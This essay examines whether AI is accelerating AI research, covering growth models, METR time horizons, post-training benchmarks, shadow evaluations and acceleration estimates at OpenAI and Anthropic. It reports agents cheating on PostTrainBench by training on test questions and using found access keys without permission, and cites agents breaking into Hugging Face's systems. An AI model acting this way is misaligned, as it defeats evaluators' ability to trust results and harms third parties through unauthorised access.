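Steady doubling is ordinary exponential growth, at 16-fold a year. The other pattern soon exceeds any exponential but never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

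Ord proves that when progress comes in steps, growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model, the total time is finite, and even a gain of one point per generation would be enough. If the generations instead take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, the total time has no limit. About 30 generations fit into the first year and more than 1,600 into the second, but any finite period contains only a finite number of them, so growth stays finite however large the gain per generation.

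*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by adding a delay to Chan and colleagues' model. Research labour depends on the AI systems of some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current software. Without the delay, and with an *r* of about 1.39, capability in this version of the model becomes infinite after about 17 months. Any fixed delay prevents this. With a three-month delay, the number of capability doublings eventually doubles every 6.4 months. An AI that had doubled in capability 10 times, to about a thousand times its starting level, would have doubled 20 times 6.4 months later, to about a million times that level.

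Such results rule out a mathematical singularity but not an intelligence explosion, since even a steady tenfold speedup would compress years of progress into months. For most purposes, how short the generation time can get matters more than whether it could reach zero. In Li and colleagues' model, halving the delay halves the 6.4 months.

Ord thinks the generation time probably has a minimum. He suggests that growth might speed up while AI systems cut the generation time from human to machine timescales, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate once the time can fall no further, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit on its ability. So far, however, frontier pretraining runs have been getting longer.

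A company could stop its training runs earlier and accept less capable models. On the same chips, a six-week run uses half the computing power of a three-month run. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, halving the computing power lowers a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about five points. Doubling the efficiency of the training software would recover those points, but the company would then have used that improvement to get an equally good model sooner instead of a better one.

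After training, a company can improve a model in a shorter loop by post-training it repeatedly without going back to pretraining. It can also improve the software the model uses to operate tools, which Ord says may take only seconds per round. He expects these short loops to run out of improvements quickly because they leave most of the system unchanged. If a company updates its model every week, and the first update makes it 10% better and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the model is 20% better after four weeks but only 21% better after three months. If every update instead added 5%, the model would become almost twice as good in three months, nearly matching a new generation in the table's first pattern. Li and colleagues' result doesn't cover a system with an immediate feedback loop alongside the delayed one, so it would apply less to real companies if quick updates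 kept producing gains.

Chan and colleagues say that there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training could hold back progress. Laboratories could supply some by reporting their generation times, as Ord proposes, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They would need to count from the day one model starts helping with research to the day its successor does, including testing and deployment. Comparing successive post-training updates to one base model would show how soon the gains run out. These records would show whether generation times were falling and which step now took the longest. They could not prove that a singularity was coming, since that depends on how generation times behave indefinitely.

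### Dividing up the research

Running many projects at once helps only if the projects can proceed separately. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that growth models have neglected this limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He observes that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

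The usual models allow for some duplication of work through λ. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries ten times as fast. But the models set no maximum speed, so a trillion times as many researchers would make discoveries a million times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat this several times. Chan and colleagues, who cite his paper, add that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

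Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. It depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

effective effort = min(available effort, effort that current tools can put to use)

A laboratory might have 100,000 automated researchers and be able to use exactly that many. If the number of researchers doubles every month while the number it can use doubles every year, after a year it will have about 410 million researchers but be able to use only 200,000.

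In Trammell's model, the outcome of full automation depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the standard prediction holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees a runaway acceleration, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out.

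He gives two reasons why AI research can't be divided without limit. One is that experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. In training, each change to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but beyond a certain point only faster chips or better methods can make a single experiment finish sooner. Experiments can also depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory wants to test eight possible improvements, and each test takes a week. It can test them all in one week if they are independent, but if each depends on the result of the last, the work takes eight weeks however many researchers take part.

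A laboratory could not avoid this by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a network with 10 trillion weights, each of which can take only two values. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results. A more able researcher might need three rounds of experiments to reach a result that takes a weaker one twelve, so ability can save time even when more parallel work can't.

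The other reason is that a million researchers have to coordinate: they must avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to do next. AI has advantages over people here. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects the switch from human to automated researchers to bring a large, one-time rise in how many can usefully work together. They may also need little help to organise themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests, and the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is alarming evidence that large groups of agents can cooperate, but it doesn't show how much faster 1,200 of them would make a discovery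 than 100.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks companies should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. Today's AI teams, however, are less varied than human ones.

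*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that new insights come strictly one after another and extra copies of an AI don't speed them up at all. On this view, copies can share routine work such as tuning settings, but not the invention of new architectures and training methods. Faster thinking would still help, and an AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in less than four days. The claim about copies seems too strong as a general rule. Several researchers can follow different hunches at the same time, and the group benefits if any one of them succeeds, even if each has to think through a hunch step by step. The argument also overstates the benefit of speed when an insight depends on an experiment, because thinking faster doesn't make the experiment finish sooner.

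Trammell proposes a test that a laboratory could run now. The laboratory would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. If 1,000 agents got no further in a week than 100 did, the limit on how many agents are useful would be near 100 for that problem. Every group would start from the same point, so the results would distinguish losses due to parallel work from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The laboratory would have to give each agent the same experiment compute, or a shortage of chips might be mistaken for a failure of coordination. It would also have to repeat the test as its coordination tools improved to learn how quickly the limit was rising, which Trammell's model requires as an input.

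Total progress alone would not show why a larger group of agents did better. *GitSwarm* (2026) describes a system in which agents keep their experiments in a shared repository so that others can build on them. Its performance improved on research tasks lasting several hours, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show how much the agents benefited from one another's discoveries. To measure that, investigators would have to trace which earlier results each agent had used. This would also show how many improvements had to come in sequence and how many the agents could have found at the same time.

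## How AI systems perform on research tasks

Testing an AI system on research requires scoring its results. This is easiest when the task has a fixed goal, such as making a program run faster, so most tests don't measure whether the system can choose what to work on or notice that an approach has failed.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with self-contained instructions and a result that a program can check. Some come from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven research-engineering problems for comparing agents with human experts. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.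 An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If *k* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person 6.75 hours.

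The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. It also averages very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

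The growth is much faster than it used to be. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, or a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would fall back towards that pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure does not show this slowdown yet. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues cite what they call tentative extrapolations, in which AI automates months-long research projects by then.

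However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling in task length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth may have come from the range where difficulty barely rose, but today's horizons are far beyond it.

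Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the AI system has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### The same measure on a laboratory's own work

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. The people it times are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

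OpenAI estimated that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of its researchers' real tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, at two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's estimate of 27 hours.

The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict 80% success on tasks 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

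Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. At ten times the speed, METR's 27 hours would be under three hours for a researcher at OpenAI, which would explain nearly all of the gap at 50% success but much less of it at 80%. Real work probably includes more tasks than METR's tests do that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing background. If more than a fifth of all tasks were like that, no agent could reach 80% success at any length.

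Agents are improving quickly on OpenAI's tasks too. In March they completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they had a higher success rate on tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, whereas on METR's trend it would have almost quadrupled. Naam finds that at 80% success, task length grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

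### Post-training a small model

Most of METR's tasks are single pieces of engineering, whereas *PostTrainBench* (2026) covers a whole stage of AI development on a small scale. An agent receives a base model, a test that the model should do well on, and ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes the agent's work as finding data, choosing a training recipe, training the model and continuing to improve the result.

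In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers post-trained. Agents have since come closer, at least on one base model, Qwen3-4B. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that this model averaged 4.5% before post-training, 36.5% after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had trained it, and 44.8% in the developer's version. The agent therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. The table gives the scores in percent.

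| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
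| HumanEval (short programs) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol trained a model that beat the developer's model at calling tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 trained one that did so on medical questions. The agents had the advantage of training for one test at a time, while the developer had to produce a single model that does everything reasonably well. But the agents had only ten hours on one chip, which is very little for this kind of work.

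Agents also cheated in the original experiments. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate data. A company that let agents post-train its next model would have to check that the gains were real.

Later systems raise the scores partly by organising the agent's work for it. One keeps a tree of alternative attempts at preparing data and a record of what has worked. RSI-Dojo instead generates many practice tasks so that a model can learn post-training as a skill. Both approaches work because someone has already chosen the target. Ten hours on one chip is also too little to find out whether a method works at full scale.

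### Research problems with an automatic score

In April 2026 Anthropic had a team of AI agents work in parallel on a problem from AI safety research, which was to find better ways of training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They measure how close the strong model comes to one trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the one trained on the weak model's answers scores 75%, the training method has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Chan and colleagues count the agents' result among the cases in which AI has beaten human experts.

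*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the human comparison as bounded and classifies the problem as verifiable, because the trained model's performance gives the score. The agents could try a method, see its score and try another. In the situation the research is meant to prepare for, nobody would have the correct answers needed to calculate that score.

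The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents, using a large-scale search, beat a human baseline at speeding up NanoGPT training. METR's agents had stalled early on the same problem, but that may have had more to do with that particular run than with the limits of automated research in general.

A laboratory with too few chips to test every idea would gain a lot from an AI system that could predict which ones will work. Suppose one idea in ten is good. A laboratory that picks at random needs ten experiments for each success. If a model selects 80% of the good ideas and only 20% of the bad ones, then from every hundred ideas it selects 8 good ones and 18 bad ones, and the laboratory needs about three experiments for each success. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts in some situations which ideas will work and which next steps are worth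 taking. That is direct evidence against the view that AI systems are entirely incapable of research judgement. But researchers can test these predictions only on ideas whose results are known, which are usually ideas that somebody thought worth trying. A laboratory's AI agents would have to sort through their own ideas, most of which nobody has filtered.

Having good ideas may be harder than ranking them. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether models can use the bibliography of a paper they have not read to recover its central idea. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.2 on machine learning papers and between 14 and 15 in each of five other sciences. It averaged 15.4 on papers from before February 2026 and 12.0 on later ones, perhaps because it remembered some of the earlier work. The test is an imperfect measure of the ability to have good ideas, since a model might propose a better idea than the paper's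 and get no credit.

### A paper that passed peer review

Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that generates a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Nature published an account of it in March 2026. Sakana had submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers judged them without knowing who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

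Sakana's result was the first good evidence that one system could complete every step from idea to paper, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the research. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conferences do, and peer review is inconsistent even at those conferences. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Even if each of Sakana's three papers had only a one in five chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about half the time. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer could submit many papers and report only the successes, though Sakana disclosed all three submissions.

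The company Intology reported in 2025 that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test as open-ended as writing a paper, but with better judges. In their shadow evaluations, an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't have seen the findings in training or look them up. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

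The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a group including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model is suited to.

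Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question through OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. It had $3,000 for running the model, additional GPU credits, its own computer and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and get its drafts reviewed by a subagent acting as a conference referee and by three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents had five days to finish. When they handed in drafts that they themselves rated as weak rejects, the team gave them a sixth day.

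The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables received a 1. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the personas paper. Both graders thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was very hard to follow.

Twelve of the study's collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak accept was 30%. Nearly all of them also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired GPU machines that kept crashing. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw itself.

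Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, close to the ones the human authors had first tried, but their research went wrong early. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but after five hours a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, and it dropped the other two. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments on data it had artificially altered. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could do the job, a conclusion that one grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

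In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the referee subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Both agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims. Neither started over, although either could have launched a new subagent with no information about the failed approach.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Each left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. On PostTrainBench, too, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how long things take, and underestimate how much they could do in the time left. The agents also lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the strongest reviewing tool, which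 the team had already paid for.

The team found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. The graders found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly.

If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could train agents to do better open-ended research by using the reviewers' verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, much as they now use automatic checks of proofs. But both of these papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out whether the reviewers can tell the difference, someone would have to test them on good papers too.

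To check that OpenClaw had not caused the poor results, the team repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better at finding a real dataset to work with. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on going through hypotheses, so it had little left to test the best one properly, and it made no novel contribution.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The set-up may also have pushed the agents towards weak papers, because they had to submit something and could not just report that they had made no progress. I doubt that bias explains the two rejections, because the AI reviewers also rejected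 the papers.

 How far the result extends to other research questions is much less certain.

The study, published in August 2026, also predates the strongest current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its team planned further runs with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic had limited what the public version of Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so tests of that version may understate the model's ability.

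### Newer models on work that needs judgement

Other tests give some idea of how these newer models might do. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The result comes from OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, and it is a reason for caution about the good engineering in the shadow evaluations. A mistake in a research project can be harder to notice than one that crashes a machine, because it may only make the results slightly worse. Finding it requires a good idea of what the results should have been.

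METR's November update included tasks without an automatic score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which is part of a frontier company's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

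Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which top the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is indirect evidence, because much of Epoch AI's work is research about AI rather than building AI systems, but it suggests that the gap between test scores and usable work persists in the latest models.

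### Steps that no test covers

Together, these tests cover writing and running experiments, post-training a small model, proposing hypotheses, ranking ideas and writing up results. The best evidence on large training runs comes from OpenAI's figures on its own work, in which agents were much less successful at launching runs (35%) than at monitoring them.

No AI system in these tests decides which questions a whole laboratory should pursue or how to divide its chips among them. The AI Scientist chose its own ideas, but only for workshop papers. The tests also don't cover judging whether an improvement in a small model will carry over to a frontier model, or discovering a new architecture whose advantages do. Tests of these steps would be slow and expensive, and a single result could be due to luck.

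Companies could test some of this judgement cheaply with their own records. They would give an agent the small-scale results of ideas from past projects, ask it to predict which ideas had helped in the final training run, and compare its predictions with those their researchers made at the time. The ideas would have to be absent from the agent's training data.

The loop is also untested. PostTrainBench comes closest, since it has one AI system train another, but the resulting models are far too weak to do research. To test the loop, a company would have to let an AI system develop its successor with little human help, then measure whether the successor was better at developing the next one.

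## Whether AI is already speeding up AI development

Companies already run a version of the loop, in which people direct AI systems that help build later ones. The companies' records can show whether this help has sped up progress, but not what an AI system would do alone. People have interpreted the same evidence very differently. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who thought full automation was on its way and others who saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

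### Code, researchers and progress

It is easy to confuse how much of a company's code AI writes, how much more each researcher gets done, and how much faster the company's models improve. A large increase in the share of code AI writes may make researchers only modestly more productive and speed up model improvement even less.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. Anthropic estimates that in August, AI was doing 26% of the company's research with only high-level supervision. The second figure is much lower because research involves much more than coding, and because Claude writes much of its code under closer direction. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

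The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

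Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the figure implies a large gain. In July 2026 he argued in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic get done. A rough calculation shows how an eightfold rise can shrink to a doubling. Suppose that coding accounts for a share *s* of a researcher's output, and that code and other work combine as labour and compute do when σ is 1. If the researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else:

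gain in output = 8^*s*

The gain is 1.5 times if *s* is a fifth, 2 times if *s* is a third, and 2.8 times if *s* is a half. The gain would be smaller if the extra code were less useful than the old code.

Doubling every researcher's output would not double the company's progress. If staff supply a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, doubling their output would multiply that effort by the cube root of two, a rise of about 26%. An eightfold increase in code that doubled researchers' output could therefore speed up research by only about a quarter.

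Researchers' output is hard to measure. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR began a second study that August with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, the people who expected AI to help most were the least willing to do tasks without it, so the experiment lost the cases in which AI mattered most. METR (2026) wrote that the true speedup could be much higher for those missing people and tasks, though it still considered people's own estimates quite unreliable.

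### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. These figures measure the AI used in research rather than its results, so an agent that runs all day and fails counts as much as one that succeeds. Over half of the agents' successes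 on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The number of experiments is closer to a measure of research output. In August, the number run per active experimenter was higher than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for most of the increase. Attendance at office hours is easier to interpret. Several teams held these sessions to help researchers fix failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting, so AI seems to have removed a source of delay.

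OpenAI expects its overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit. An episode in August suggests that chips were already scarce. New security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, because they quickly moved enough work onto the chips to offset about 85% of the decline.

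### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's figures don't include an estimate of how much faster its models are improving. METR tried to estimate this for Anthropic and published the result on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, as well as internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not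 ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing computing power.

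The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its small model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. For these models, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees gained access, which is roughly when a model can start helping with research.

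The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide how to place easy and hard tasks on one scale, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Spacing the tasks differently can therefore make nearly all of the acceleration disappear, which is a practical counterpart to Chalmers's difficulty in choosing a scale for intelligence.

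| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

The estimate that includes other developers' models could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR did not decide between these explanations.

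METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the company's scores would normally have risen by 10 points a year but rose by only 8. If they now rise by 15, the pace is almost 1.9 times the old one but only 1.5 times the normal one.

Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress since 2023, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon. The best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that trend was two to three times steeper. People developed that method, and it raised the pace across the industry. Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, more than a year after the first reasoning models appeared, so it needs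 further explanation. But another improvement in training could have had a similar effect.

All of these measures favour tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so results may not carry over to work with less definite goals. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of automatic tests. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' practical effects.

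### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have been growing and contributing to progress. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year, 5 from larger training runs and 5 from better software. If they now rise by 19 points and larger runs still contribute 5, software must contribute 14, almost three times as much as before. Progress in software may therefore have to more than double for the overall pace to double.

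Several possible causes remain. Anthropic has hired many more researchers, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. More computing power for experiments could also help, even if training runs kept growing at the same rate. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure.

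The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress with AI would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it. This is slightly less than the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy uses as a threshold, which helps explain why informed people disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

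Staff gave much larger figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to vote on how many times more productive AI made them. In October, those using the most capable internal model reported an average of about 12 times, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and estimated only their own speed.

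The 12-fold figure is still compatible with a doubling of the company's pace. If staff supply a third of research effort, making each of them 12 times as productive would multiply research effort by the cube root of 12, about 2.3. The agreement may be a coincidence, since such estimates are so unreliable. But the polls are about individual output, so they don't prove that Anthropic is progressing 12 times as fast, and the fact that it plainly isn't is no reason to dismiss them.

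In an interview with METR, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Here AI speeds up the work of turning an idea into an experiment. Employees told METR that AI still contributes mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that AI working autonomously would soon contribute more. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

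METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the following 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This would be an important answer to critics who expect a shortage of experiments to hold back automated research, but METR said it was not confident in the finding. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The period is also short. A company that is still adding chips could go a year without hitting a bottleneck, even if a fixed supply of chips would soon become one.

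### What outsiders can check

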